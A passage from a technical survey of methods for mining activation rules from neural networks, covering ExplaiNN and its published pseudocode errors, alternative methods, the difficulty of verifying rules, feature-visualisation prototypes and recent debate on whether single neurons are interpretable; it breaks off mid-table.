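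Step 3 gives each tail neuron at most one rule, and step 4 replaces two rules with one, so the final model has no more rules than the tail layer has neurons, and no neuron is in two tails. As a result, a neuron can be listed as shared by classes it responds to very differently. Suppose P is on in 99 of the 100 images of a 4, in 60 of the 100 images of a 9, and never otherwise. Stating where the rules hold would take 100.1 bits with two separate rules and 142.5 with a joint rule, so separate rules would give the shorter description. But the search can't give P two rules. It can use either a rule for 4s alone, which leaves 60 scattered activations that take over 300 bits to list, or the joint rule. It will end up with the joint rule, whose confidence of 0.795 fits neither digit. Checking whether a neuron is equally typical of the classes in a head therefore requires its confidence for each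 class.

Fischer and colleagues put the worst-case time for new rules on the order of N × T × H³ and for merging on the order of N × T⁴ × H, where H and T are the numbers of items in the head and tail layers. In his thesis, Fischer revised the total to N × (T × H × log H + T⁴). Under either bound, doubling the tail layer can multiply the merging time by 16. Actual runs were much faster because few rules survive to be merged. On ordinary hardware, ExplaiNN took minutes for MNIST and for a set of flower photographs, and up to six hours for ImageNet.

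The runs produced between a few hundred and 3,000 rules, with more for larger networks and later layers. That is far more manageable than millions, but reading 3,000 rules at one minute each would still take 50 hours. Readers will therefore tend to look at only a selection, which can be biased even if the mining was not.

### Errors in the published pseudocode

The supplement describes the search in three algorithms. These contain errors, and Fischer's thesis reprints them with the main ones uncorrected, so a program that follows them literally won't work.

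- Algorithm 1, which builds new rules, computes the gain as the old length minus the new one. It then accepts a rule only if this number is negative, which means that the rule makes the description longer. The subtraction should be the other way round, as in Algorithm 2. The algorithm also stores each trial in the variable that it finally returns, so the last trial overwrites the best one.
- Algorithm 3, the main loop, returns the list of candidate merges and not the model. It also never copies an improved model back into M. If any merge saves bits, the loop repeats from the same starting point for ever.
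- The supplement lets a head apply where the union of head and row has at least k items. That is true of every row. The main paper correctly has the intersection.
- The letter k stands for the tail threshold in the definition of robust rules, but for the head threshold in the description of the search.

The description-length formula for robust rules, as written, counts some activations twice, once in the second error matrix and once among the leftovers. Fischer and Vreeken avoid this in GRAB by removing every row where a rule applies from the leftovers of its tail items, whether or not the rule holds there. The C++ source code published by Fischer and colleagues, dated June 2021, is a safer guide than the pseudocode.

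### Tests with planted rules

Nobody knows the true rules of a trained network, so Fischer and colleagues tested the search on artificial tables in which they had planted rules. Each table had 10,000 rows. In the first test, they planted 10, 50, 100, 200, 300 or 500 rules, with up to five items in each head and in each tail. The items in a head were mutually exclusive, like class labels. Each rule had a frequency between 2% and 8% and a confidence between 50% and 100%. They then flipped 0.1% of the entries at random and added five columns of noise. Counting only exact matches, ExplaiNN achieved high precision (most of the rules it returned were planted) and high recall (it found most of the planted rules). It returned no redundant rules.

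The second test used 100 rules whose head items occur together, and raised the share of flipped entries from 0.1% to 10% in six steps, with ten runs at each setting. Fischer and colleagues report that ExplaiNN is robust even when the table contains almost as much noise as signal. If heads and tails average three items each, a row has about 600 entries, and the rules switch on about 26 of them. Flipping 10% of the entries changes about 60, so at that level there is more noise than signal.

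This is good evidence that the search works when the data fit its assumptions, but real activations fit them less well. The planted tables consist of the kind of rule that ExplaiNN looks for, and their noise affects each entry independently, whereas a dark photograph may weaken hundreds of neurons at once. The planted rules also occur often, whereas a class can be rare. One digit makes up about 10% of MNIST, but one ImageNet class makes up only about 0.1% of the photographs.

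The tests also don't show that a relation is absent when ExplaiNN finds no rule for it. The search is greedy, meaning that it takes the best step available without looking further ahead, and the usual guarantees for greedy search don't hold for this problem. Those guarantees typically require that adding a rule to a larger set never helps more than adding it to a smaller one. Fischer and Vreeken give a counterexample with 1,000 rows, in which B is on 700 times. One rule already covers 500 of these, and two further rules could cover 100 each. Adding the first of the two shortens the list of leftovers by 252.5 bits, and adding the second shortens it by another 464.4. A search that evaluates rules one at a time can therefore reject a rule that would have helped in combination with another.

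The sorted list in step 3 can also make the search miss relations. It does little harm with classes of equal size, since the classes with the highest confidence are usually the best choice for a head of a given size. The risk is greater between hidden layers. Suppose a neuron is on exactly when two neurons in the head layer are both on, and each of those is on in half the images, independently of the other. The rule with both in its head has a confidence of 1, but each alone reaches only 0.5. With θ at 0.6, neither is listed, so the search never tries the pair.

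A rule cannot have a negation such as "not 9" as a condition, so a neuron that is on for every digit except 9 can only appear in a rule whose head lists all the other digits. Fischer suggests adding negations in future work, on the grounds that networks also use the absence of features.

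## Choosing among other ways of mining activation rules

NeSyFOLD, which derives logical rules from convolutional filters, does allow negation. In an example from *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, an image shows a kitchen if filter 54 is on and filter 3 is off. But the conclusion of a NeSyFOLD rule is a class, so the rules do not link one hidden layer to another. Most alternatives to ExplaiNN also have neurons in the head and a class in the tail, and this affects which neurons they pick out.

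### The direction of a rule

The confidence of a rule from a class to a neuron is the share of the class's images in which the neuron is on. The confidence of the reverse rule is the share of images activating the neuron that belong to the class. The two values can be very different. Suppose there are 1,000 equally common classes, and a neuron is on in every image of a pug and in 1% of all other images. Then {pug} → {neuron} has confidence 1, while {neuron} → {pug} has confidence 1/(1 + 999 × 0.01), or about 9%.

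Rules from neurons to classes have especially low confidence when the neuron is shared, so ranking them by confidence pushes shared neurons down the list. For example, if a neuron is on for every image of seven dog breeds and for nothing else, the rule from each breed to the neuron has confidence 1, but the rule from the neuron to each breed has confidence of only 1/7.

Lift avoids this dependence on direction. It is the confidence divided by the share of all images in which the tail is on:

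lift(X → Y) = confidence(X → Y) / (n(Y) / N)

A lift of 1 means that X and Y are independent. Lift is the same for a rule and its reverse, and it is about 91 for the pug neuron and 143 for the neuron shared by seven breeds. *BIRDNet* (2026), which builds networks from mined rules, ranks rules from neurons to classes by confidence but also reports lift, because a common class can inflate confidence.

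Single neurons can be sorted into shared and class-specific ones without mining rules. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) computes, for each neuron in an audio model, the share of recordings in each sound class that turn it on. It then scores the neuron based on the entropy of these shares. If the shares are scaled to add up to 1, a neuron that responds to only one class has an entropy of 0 bits, one that responds equally to two classes has 1 bit, and one that responds equally to ten has 3.32 bits. The method first discards the 5% of neurons with the least activation, since a neuron that came on only once would otherwise look perfectly class-specific. This scoring takes little computation, but it does not show which neurons act together.

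### From image patches to rules about filters

Meynen, Behzadi-Khormouji and Oramas, in *Interpreting Deep Models by Explaining Their Predictions* (2023), mine rules only from the parts of an image that influenced the prediction. Their procedure has seven steps:

1. Run an image through the network and compute a heatmap with Grad-CAM, a saliency method that uses the last convolutional layer to show which regions supported the predicted class.
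2. Place square windows at random on the heatmap and keep the one with the highest total. Set that region of the heatmap to zero and repeat until there are k candidate patches.
3. Black out the candidates in the image one at a time, measuring the class score each time. Stop when the score changes by less than 0.1 from one patch to the next, and keep the patches used so far.
4. Enlarge the last convolutional layer's activation maps to the size of the image. For each patch, add up every filter's values inside the patch. The filters with the highest totals (5, 10 or 25 of them in the experiments) and the predicted class form one transaction.
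5. Within each class, find all sets of filters that appear together in more than half of the transactions.
6. Remove the class labels and count how often each of these sets appears in the transactions of all classes together.
7. Turn the sets into rules from filters to a class, and keep the ten rules per class with the highest product of support and confidence.

Meynen and colleagues applied this to two networks trained on ImageNet, VGG16 and ResNet50. Each rule comes with the patches that produced it, so a reader can see what the filters responded to. The activations come from whole images, whereas Li, Liu and colleagues ran cropped patches through the network, which means enlarging them to a size and shape unlike those of the training images.

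The ranking in step 7 favours class-specific filters. Suppose every class has the same number of patches, and support is measured within the class. A set of filters that appears in only one class has confidence 1, and step 5 guarantees that its support is above 0.5, so their product is also above 0.5. If a set is equally common in two classes, its confidence is 0.5 and the product cannot exceed 0.5. With four classes, the product cannot exceed 0.25. Shared sets therefore enter the list only if fewer than ten sets appear exclusively in that class. Meynen and colleagues nevertheless found filters shared by several dog breeds, which suggests that few sets are completely exclusive.

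The procedure also brings back some of the repetition that ExplaiNN's scoring removes, so several of the ten places can go to variations on one group of filters. Another weakness is that step 4 compares raw totals, so a filter whose outputs are large everywhere can appear in almost every transaction.

### Rules that depart from a background model

INSIDE-GNN avoids finding repetitive rules by keeping a record of what the rules found so far explain. Veyrin-Forrer, Kamal and colleagues (2024) developed it in *On GNN explanability with activation rules* for graph neural networks, which classify graphs such as molecules, with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. Each layer computes a set of numbers for every node from the previous layer's numbers for that node and its neighbours. After three layers, a node's numbers depend on everything up to three edges away, much as a convolutional neuron's activation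 depends on its receptive field.

The table has one row per node and one column per neuron, with the usual threshold of zero. A rule has the form "if these neurons in one layer are all on at the same node, the network assigns the graph to this class", where the class is one of two.

The background model gives each entry in the table a probability of being on. At first, these probabilities reflect only how active each node and each neuron is overall. An entry that is on contributes −log₂ p bits, where p is its probability, so unexpected activations count for more. For each graph that supports the rule, INSIDE-GNN adds the bits for the rule's neurons at the node where the total is highest. It sums these totals over the graphs and divides by 1 + 0.6m, where m is the number of neurons in the rule. The final score is the result for the rule's class minus the result for the other class, with weights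 to correct for unequal class sizes.

The paper illustrates this with four small graphs and a two-neuron rule that two graphs of one class support. The neurons have probabilities of 0.346 and 0.556 at the relevant node of the first graph, and 0.474 and 0.762 in the second. These probabilities give 3.85 bits and a score of 3.85/2.2 = 1.75. The paper reports 3.13 bits because its table of probabilities lists the neurons in a different order from its table of activations. After choosing the highest-scoring rule, INSIDE-GNN sets the probabilities of the entries it covers to 1. Those entries add no bits to later rules, so a near-copy of the first rule scores poorly.

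Unlike ExplaiNN's greedy search, INSIDE-GNN's search is exhaustive and skips only sets of neurons that cannot beat the best rule so far. Mining took from three minutes to two and a half days on networks with just 20 neurons per layer, which allows about a million sets. The search would be infeasible for a layer with 4,096 neurons, as in VGG-S. Raj and Mileo's *ActiMine-GNN* (2026) instead uses a standard algorithm to find frequent sets, ranks them by confidence, and fits a small decision tree to the best ones.

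To test whether the rules capture the network's behaviour, Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues trained a decision tree to predict the network's output from the number of nodes at which each rule's neurons were on. The tree matched the network on 86% to 98% of test graphs across six datasets, using 20 to 60 rules. The 89% match on a dataset about whether molecules cross the blood–brain barrier is less impressive because 76% of those molecules belong to one class.

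They also used the rules to explain individual predictions, by deleting the part of a graph where a rule applied. On a dataset of mutagenic and harmless molecules, deleting ten edges changed 60% of predictions, against 40% for the best competing method. But for each graph they chose the rule whose deletion had the largest effect, which gives INSIDE-GNN an advantage on this measure. When they kept only the ten edges, INSIDE-GNN did worse than the same competitor, with 44% of predictions changing instead of 34%.

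An earlier paper, *What Does My GNN Really Capture?* (Veyrin-Forrer, Kamal and colleagues, 2022), added a way to picture the rules. Its method, DISCERN, builds a small graph edge by edge, searching for one that activates the neurons in a rule and still looks realistic. This graph serves the same purpose as a prototype for a group of neurons in an image classifier. DISCERN's graphs came closer to the rules than those from the other methods tested, with an average distance of 3.39 on the mutagenicity data, compared with 4.13 for random graphs.

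INSIDE-GNN can find neurons that both classes share, since some of its rules apply about equally often to both. But with only two classes, such neurons may just respond to something most graphs contain. INSIDE-GNN mines each layer separately, so it does not produce rule chains.

### Class-specific patterns in very wide tables

A table with one column for each position in a large convolutional layer is too wide for ExplaiNN. *Finding Interpretable Class-Specific Patterns through Efficient Neural Search* (Walter, Fischer and Vreeken, 2023) presents DiffNaps, which can process tables with hundreds of thousands of columns by training a second, much simpler neural network on them.

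Each hidden neuron of this second network represents one pattern, meaning a set of columns that tend to be on together. Its weights lie between 0 and 1, and on every pass the network randomly rounds each weight to 0 or 1, with the weight as the probability of a 1. A hidden neuron comes on if enough of its columns are on, and it always needs at least two. The network uses the hidden neurons that are on to reconstruct the original row and predict its class. Reconstruction favours patterns that cover much of the data, while classification favours those that differ between classes. After training, a fixed cut-off turns each weight into 0 or 1, so the patterns can be read directly from the weights.

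Walter and colleagues call a pattern p differential for class k if k has both the highest P(p | k) and the highest P(k | p) of any class. These are the two directions of confidence described above, and when all classes are equally common, the same class always has the highest value of both. A pattern that occurs in 90% of the 4s and 89% of the 9s is differential only for the 4s, so DiffNaps is a poor choice for finding shared traits.

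DiffNaps does handle large tables well. On a table of human genetic variation with 225,000 columns and six populations, it found 732 patterns with an average of seven columns each. On artificial tables with planted patterns, erasing up to 20% of the ones in those patterns barely affected its results. With about 100 columns or fewer, it was no better than other methods, so it offers little advantage for a layer as small as the 64-neuron one in the MNIST network.

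Nobody seems to have applied DiffNaps to neuron activations. Walter and colleagues tested it on artificial, medical and genetic data. It is hard to predict how well their results would carry over, because activation tables can be much denser. The published recipe for the artificial data turns on about 4% of the entries in a table with 5,000 columns, whereas Agrawal, Girshick and Malik found that 21.6% were on in the last hidden layer of the network they measured. The tests also used at most 50 classes, while ImageNet has 1,000.

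### Patterns that imply an output

The on/off patterns that Prophecy looks for are meant to guarantee an output. Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019), in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, define a pattern σ as a list of neurons that must be on and neurons that must be off, with all others free. The rule is valid if

for every input x: σ(x) ⟹ P(F(x))

where F(x) is the network's output and P is some property of it, such as class 1 having the highest score. Their example is a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two hidden layers:

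- first layer: a = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), b = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
- second layer: c = ReLU(0.5a − 0.2b), d = ReLU(−0.5a + 0.1b)
- scores: c − d for class 1, d − c for class 2

If a is on and b is off, then c = 0.5a, which is positive, and d = 0, so class 1 wins. This holds for every input that produces the pattern, including untested ones. The condition that b is off is essential, because at x₁ = 5.5 and x₂ = 4.5, a is still on, but b is 10 and class 2 wins. A rule miner given only inputs with b off could report {a} → {class 1} with a confidence of 1.

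In larger networks, every path through Prophecy's decision tree that leads to a single outcome becomes a candidate rule. To prove a rule for a digit, the solver checks, for each of the other nine digits, whether any input in a region gets a higher score for that digit than for the rule's digit. The region starts as a box just large enough to contain the training images that fit the rule and their activations. If necessary, the tool can shrink the region to a single image, but the proof then only confirms what the network does with that image.

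Gopinath and colleagues took 15 seconds to prove their rule for the digit 5 that uses the ten output neurons. This was easy because the rule requires the score for 5 to be above 2,202.6 and the scores for all other digits except 9 to be below it, so eight of the nine comparisons follow from these thresholds. Their rule for the digit 2, which uses 15 neurons in the preceding hidden layer, was harder. The solver ruled out the digits 4 to 9 but ran out of time on 0, 1 and 3, and the whole process took 20 minutes.

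Prophecy's rules are a poor way to list the neurons associated with a class. A decision tree picks neurons that help separate the outcomes, and once it has used one neuron, adding another that is on for the same images doesn't help. Five neurons that act together might therefore appear in the rules as a single neuron. However, the property P can be anything that depends on the output, so a user interested in a neuron shared by 4s and 9s could search for patterns that guarantee a prediction of either 4 or 9.

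### How hard it is to check a rule

The solver's timeouts reflect a general difficulty. Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, proved that deciding whether a rule from inputs to outputs holds for a ReLU network is co-NP-complete. A single counterexample refutes a rule and is quick to check, but showing that none exists is as hard as showing that no assignment of true and false satisfies a given logical formula. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can check rules in polynomial time for every network.

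To prove this, Wurm builds a network that evaluates a formula and whose output can reach 1 only if some assignment satisfies it. The rule "if all inputs are between 0 and 1, the output is below 1" then holds exactly when the formula cannot be satisfied.

Proving a rule is difficult when we don't know which neurons are on. Once the state of every neuron is known, the network is a linear function, and a standard linear programming solver can quickly find a counterexample or show that none exists. If u neurons could be either on or off, there are up to 2^u combinations to consider. A rule that specifies more neurons leaves fewer combinations and is easier to prove, but applies to fewer inputs. Gopinath and colleagues note that a rule specifying all neurons may cover only the original input and a few others very close to it.

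Wurm's result concerns the worst case, so many individual rules may still be easy to check. It also concerns rules without exceptions. An ExplaiNN rule with confidence 0.8 already has known exceptions, so it is better checked by running new images through the network and counting again how often it holds than by seeking a proof. For large networks, Gopinath and colleagues themselves suggest settling for rules that hold with at least a chosen probability, which amounts to a confidence threshold.

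Wurm also examined sets of rules that put bounds on inputs and outputs. It is co-NP-hard to decide whether any network could satisfy all the rules in such a set, or whether the rules determine the output for every input. A finite set of these rules can determine a ReLU network's exact output everywhere only if that output is constant, so even a perfect list would leave out part of what any other ReLU network computes.

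*Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) recommends finding patterns statistically and then trying to prove them, which it calls "identify then verify". For activation rules, this would mean mining with a fast method and using the solver only for the few rules that something depends on. A rule from a class to neurons would have to be reversed before the solver could try to prove it, and the reversed rule may be false even if the original has no exceptions.

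### Which method suits which purpose

| Purpose | Method | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Find groups of neurons shared by several classes, or build rule chains | ExplaiNN | Limited to several thousand neurons |
| Rank single neurons from class-specific to shared | Entropy across classes | Does not find groups |
| Link convolutional filters to a class and to image patches | Meynen and colleagues' procedure | Ranking favours class-specific filters |
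| Find non-repetitive rules in a small graph network | INSIDE-GNN | Exhaustive search, two classes |
| Find class-specific patterns among 100,000 or more neurons | DiffNaps | Apparently untried on activations |
| Guarantee an output for a region of inputs | Prophecy | Proofs can time out or cover little |

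## Working out what a group of neurons responds to

A rule identifies neurons only by number, whichever method finds it. For instance, the VGG-S rule for seven dog breeds lists five of the 4,096 neurons in layer FC7. The breed names are the only clue to what these five neurons detect. To find out, a researcher has to examine synthetic or real images that activate them together.

### Synthesising an image for a whole group

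To make a prototype, a program adjusts an image until it strongly activates the chosen neurons. Write a_j(x) for the output of neuron j when the network processes image x. For a rule with tail Y, a simple score to maximise is

J(x) = Σ over j in Y of a_j(x) − λR(x)

R(x) is a penalty for images that look unlike photographs, for example because neighbouring pixels differ sharply, and λ sets its weight. The procedure leaves the network's weights alone and changes only the image:

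1. Start from an image of random noise.
2. Run it through the network and compute J.
3. Work out how a small change to each pixel value would affect J.
4. Shift every pixel value slightly in the direction that raises J.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until J stops rising.

When Y contains only one neuron, this is the usual way to visualize it. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) point out in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* that the penalty may affect how faithfully the image shows what activates the neuron.

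For a group of neurons, the procedure can select an image that activates only one of them. For example, if one image gives five neurons outputs of 10, 0, 0, 0 and 0, and another gives each of them 1.8, the first is selected because its summed outputs are 10 rather than 9. It is therefore worth checking every neuron's output for the finished prototype.

### The seven flat-faced breeds

The seven breeds in the rule are the Japanese spaniel, Pekinese, Shih-Tzu, Lhasa, Affenpinscher, pug and Brabançon griffon. Fischer and colleagues visualised the five neurons with a method Øygard published in 2016. They had concentrated on VGG-S because this method could visualise several neurons at once and gave readable images. A face was recognisable only in the joint prototype, so they concluded that the information lies in the set of neurons acting together.

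Two explanations of the pictures fit that conclusion. One neuron might respond to dark eyes and another to a short nose, so that the joint prototype is a face made up of these parts. Or each neuron might respond to several unrelated things, of which the face is the only one they share. But the method might also produce clearer images for larger groups regardless of which neurons they contain, in which case the clarity of the face would be weak evidence about the rule.

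The supplement, *Exploring the Inner Life of Neural Networks with Robust Rules*, reports that larger tails generally gave sharper and more interesting prototypes. This finding is compatible with all three explanations. The published pictures include few large groups. Of the 20 prototypes in its two main galleries for VGG-S, 11 come from groups of two neurons, five from groups of three, and four from groups of five to eight.

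Prototypes of other groups would help decide between the explanations. These groups could be five FC7 neurons chosen at random, or five that activate for dogs but belong to different rules. The second comparison is stricter, because about 120 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are dogs and many groups of neurons might produce some kind of dog's face. Fischer and colleagues report neither comparison.

GoogLeNet's prototypes were harder to interpret. The supplement attributes this to a known weakness of the prototyping method used for that network, not to the rules. That may be right, but it would also make a clear prototype only weak evidence for a rule, since an unclear one would not count against it.

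People also choose and name the pictures. The publications show prototypes for only a few dozen of ExplaiNN's rules, with the class labels next to each one. Someone who has just read "pug" and "Pekinese" will find a flat face more easily. The supplement explains one rule shared by a mushroom and two butterflies by suggesting that the butterflies' dotted wings resemble a mushroom cap. Fischer and colleagues acknowledge that prototypes leave "room for interpretation". A simple safeguard would be to show people the prototype without its labels and ask them to pick the right set of classes from several.

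### Collecting photographs that activate the group

The alternative to synthesis is to search a collection of real images. For a rule's tail, one could keep the photographs in which at least k of its neurons are on, divide each neuron's output by its average so that none dominates, and rank the photographs by the sum of the scaled outputs. For the flat-faced rule, the collection should include cats, monkeys and people as well as dogs, since Fischer and colleagues mined the rule from dog photographs alone. If many Persian cats ranked near the top, "flat face" would be a better description than "flat-faced dog".

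Photographs are useful because they are the kind of input the network normally processes, but the things in them tend to occur together. Dog eyes usually come with dog faces, so a set of photographs may not show which of the two a neuron responds to. Cropping helps if the neurons correspond to positions in the image. Meynen and colleagues' procedure, for example, attaches image patches to each rule about convolutional filters. FC7 neurons don't correspond to positions, so a researcher would have to cover one part of a photograph at a time and see when the neurons' outputs fall.

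Looking only at the strongest activations can also mislead, particularly with rules, because they count a neuron as on whenever its output is above zero. Photographs from the middle and bottom of the ranking show whether weak activations have the same cause as strong ones.

### How well synthetic pictures predict behaviour

Zimmermann and colleagues tested whether people can use synthetic pictures to predict what a network will do. They studied InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet) one filter at a time, averaging each filter's outputs over all positions. Participants saw nine reference images for a filter, then two copies of a photograph that activated it strongly, each with a different square covered. They had to choose the copy that activated the filter more. The experiment had 323 online participants, along with two of the researchers.

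Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time. People who saw no reference images were correct 60% of the time, presumably because the photograph itself contains clues. Accuracy rose to 68% with synthetic pictures and to 66% to 67% with the other kinds of reference image, including ordinary photographs. In an earlier experiment by the same group, people chose which of two different photographs produced the stronger activation, and natural reference images helped them more than synthetic ones. These results give no reason to prefer a synthetic picture to a set of photographs, though they concern single filters, and joint prototypes could do better.

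Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed in *Don't trust your eyes* that the pictures synthesized to show what a neuron responds to can be entirely unrelated to how the network treats photographs. They added a small circuit to InceptionV1 that detects whether the input is a photograph or a picture being synthesized. The altered neurons treat photographs as before but respond to something else when the input is synthetic, so their synthesized pictures can show any chosen image, such as the Mona Lisa. Accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With a different method, they made all 512 filters in one layer of ResNet-50 produce nearly the same picture without any loss of accuracy.

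A second experiment by Geirhos and colleagues is more relevant to VGG-S because it used a network, InceptionV1, that also hadn't been tampered with in this way. They made prototypes for the network's classes, ran them back through it, and compared the activations in each layer with those for photographs of the same class. In the first two thirds of the layers, a prototype of a class was about as dissimilar to photographs of that class as photographs of unrelated classes are. The similarity rose only in the last third.

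The same check would be easy to run on a rule, by feeding the joint prototype of the five neurons into VGG-S and seeing whether it activates the same neurons in earlier layers as photographs of pugs and Pekinese do. If it doesn't, the prototype shows one way to activate the group, but not the way photographs of real dogs do.

Geirhos and colleagues also proved a limit on what prototypes can guarantee. If we know a neuron's highest and lowest possible outputs and the images that produce them, we can guess the midpoint for every other image and never be wrong by more than half the range. No other way of guessing from this information has a better guarantee for neural networks in general. Two neurons could have the same prototype and the same range of 0 to 10, yet output 9 and 1 for the same photograph of a pug. The proof concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show that trained neurons usually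 differ this much. Zimmermann and colleagues' 68% suggests that the pictures carry some information in practice, though not much.

Geirhos and colleagues recommend using prototypes to explore a network rather than to confirm a hypothesis, and always together with real images. OpenAI's *Introducing Activation Atlases* shows how to go from a picture to a test. An activation atlas uses activations from many images to picture what neurons represent jointly. One atlas suggested that a network distinguished woks from frying pans partly by the presence of noodles. Adding noodles to the corner of an image fooled the network 45% of the time. A comparable test of the flat-faced rule would be to cover the face in photographs of pugs, then cover an equally large area elsewhere instead, and see which of the two switches the five neurons off.

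### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated things, so even an accurate prototype may show only one of them. Anthropic (2023) gives the standard example of a neuron (strictly a filter, in the terms used here) in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. A rule miner could find that this neuron is on for tabby cats and convertibles, and put both labels in one head. The rule would be accurate, but anyone who took it as evidence of a shared visual trait might be wrong.

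A common explanation for polysemanticity is superposition, in which a network represents more properties than it has neurons by assigning each property a combination of neurons. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains that polysemanticity is something researchers observe, and superposition is one of several possible causes of it.

*God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives a simple example of a code in which pairs of neurons represent concepts. Neurons 1 and 2 together mean cat, 1 and 3 mean chair, and 2 and 3 mean bread. Three neurons form only three pairs, so this code represents no more concepts than using one neuron for each, but 100 neurons form 4,950 pairs.

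A rule with several neurons in its tail can describe such a combination, but ExplaiNN's search puts each neuron in at most one tail. It therefore cannot return both {cat} → {1, 2} and {chair} → {1, 3}. It would more likely report {cat, chair} → {1}, {cat, bread} → {2} and {chair, bread} → {3}, which a reader could mistake for three real shared traits. ExplaiNN can recover a group such as the five flat-face neurons only if none of them is also needed in another group.

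### Mining learned directions instead

If properties correspond to combinations of neurons, one could find the combinations first and then mine rules about them. A direction is a combination with a weight for each neuron. The main tool for finding directions is the sparse autoencoder, a small second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a few directions at a time.

Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, applied this to five of InceptionV1's later layers. For the activations x at one position of a layer, the autoencoder computes

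z = TopK(W(x − b) + c)

x′ = Wᵀz + b

W, b and c are learned, and TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the others to zero. Training makes x′ as close to x as possible. Each entry of z corresponds to one direction. Bozoukov used k = 32 and 16 times as many directions as the layer has filters. A layer with 512 filters would therefore get 8,192 directions, of which at most 32 are on at any position. A rule miner could use these directions as columns, with a natural boundary between on and off.

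The directions Bozoukov presents respond to animals facing left or right, to body parts and to certain kinds of dog, such as those with fluffy white fur. These examples do not show how many of the directions can be interpreted, and naming what a direction responds to remains a problem. Bozoukov found the synthetic pictures for these layers very abstract and interpreted them alongside real images. The two usually agreed.

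The study most relevant to VGG-S examined AlexNet, an earlier ImageNet network with a similar sequence of convolutional and fully connected layers. In *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*, Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2025) compared explanations based on single neurons with explanations based on principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. The neuron-based explanations were less complete and harder to interpret because AlexNet spreads its representations over many neurons. This supports Fischer and colleagues' decision to study groups, but it also suggests that a list of neurons may be too coarse, since a rule treats all the neurons in its tail alike, whereas a direction can give them different positive or negative weights.

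### The 2026 case for neurons

Several publications in 2026 argued, partly on evidence from image classifiers, that researchers had given up on neurons too early. In October, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* blamed InceptionV1's unreadable neurons on faults in the architecture, made worse by weak tools, rather than on superposition. Almost no neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret. After improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were.

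The essay also reinterprets the neuron that responds to cats and cars. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, Cammarata thinks it responds to a V shape that both share. The neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, while round shapes inhibit it. If Cammarata is right, a rule with tabby cats and convertibles in its head would describe a real shared trait after all. The inhibition by round shapes is important evidence because almost any two objects share some contour, so a loose enough description will fit both.

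This doesn't mean that the neurons of VGG-S are readable. Like the original InceptionV1, VGG-S dates from 2014 and lacks the later improvements, although it has far fewer layers in which problems could build up. For GoogLeNet, the essay suggests that the prototyping method may not be the only reason the supplement's prototypes were hard to interpret. Fischer and colleagues visualized neurons in the last hidden layer, where Cammarata found almost nothing readable.

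The rest of the evidence concerns neurons in the MLP layers of language models, which are small fully connected networks inside a transformer. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that these neurons give as sparse a description as sparse autoencoders do. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main function, counting positive and negative outputs separately. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only 1.7% of neurons interpretable in an older model, GPT-2 XL. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives a new estimate of about 70% for GPT-2 XL, from a sample of 500 neurons. Part of the increase from 1.7% to 70% may come from a more generous standard. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*,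 Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested written descriptions of neurons by using them to predict whether a neuron would fire on a passage. In the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the predictions were 95% accurate, though the passages that made a neuron fire were compared with random text, which is easy to rule out. The study still found some genuinely polysemantic neurons. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. If image classifiers behave similarly, a threshold at zero fills the table with activations that hardly matter, and a higher threshold would give rules that are easier to interpret.

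*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, November 2026) examines both what activates neurons and what they contribute to the output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the writer of the fourth Gospel. These inputs have little in common, but in both cases the neuron pushes the model towards the word "John". In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. This is consistent with the older finding that neurons fire on unrelated inputs, because activation rules record when a neuron fires rather than what it contributes to the output.

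Their approach carries over to FC7 more easily than their percentages do. Each class score in VGG-S is a weighted sum of the FC7 outputs, so an FC7 neuron always changes the 1,000 scores in the same proportions, whatever activates it. One can therefore check the flat-face interpretation by looking up the weights from the five neurons to each class. If the neurons recognise flat-faced dogs, those weights should be high for the seven breeds and low or negative for dogs with long muzzles.

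## Separating traits shared by several classes from those of one class

To see which traits a network associates with huskies, one can collect every rule with the label husky in its head. Rules such as {husky, malamute} → Y point to neurons that several classes share, while rules with husky alone in the head give candidates for husky-specific neurons. ExplaiNN puts each neuron in at most one tail, so no neuron appears in both kinds of rule.

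Neurons in single-label rules are only candidates for class-specific neurons, because a head contains the classes that shorten the description most, and other classes may activate the neuron too. Suppose a table has 400 images, and a neuron is on in 95 of 100 huskies, 30 of 100 malamutes and nothing else. Encoding its activations takes 176 bits with husky alone in the head and 187 with both breeds. ExplaiNN would therefore report a rule for huskies alone, even though 30% of malamutes also activate the neuron. To find such overlaps, a reader has to count the neuron's activations in the table for every class.

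### Why high confidence does not make a neuron specific

The next table shows invented counts for three neurons and 100 images each of huskies, malamutes, pugs and buses.

| Neuron | Husky | Malamute | Pug | Bus | On given husky | Husky given on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 95 | 92 | 8 | 1 | 95% | 48% |
| b | 88 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 88% | 85% |
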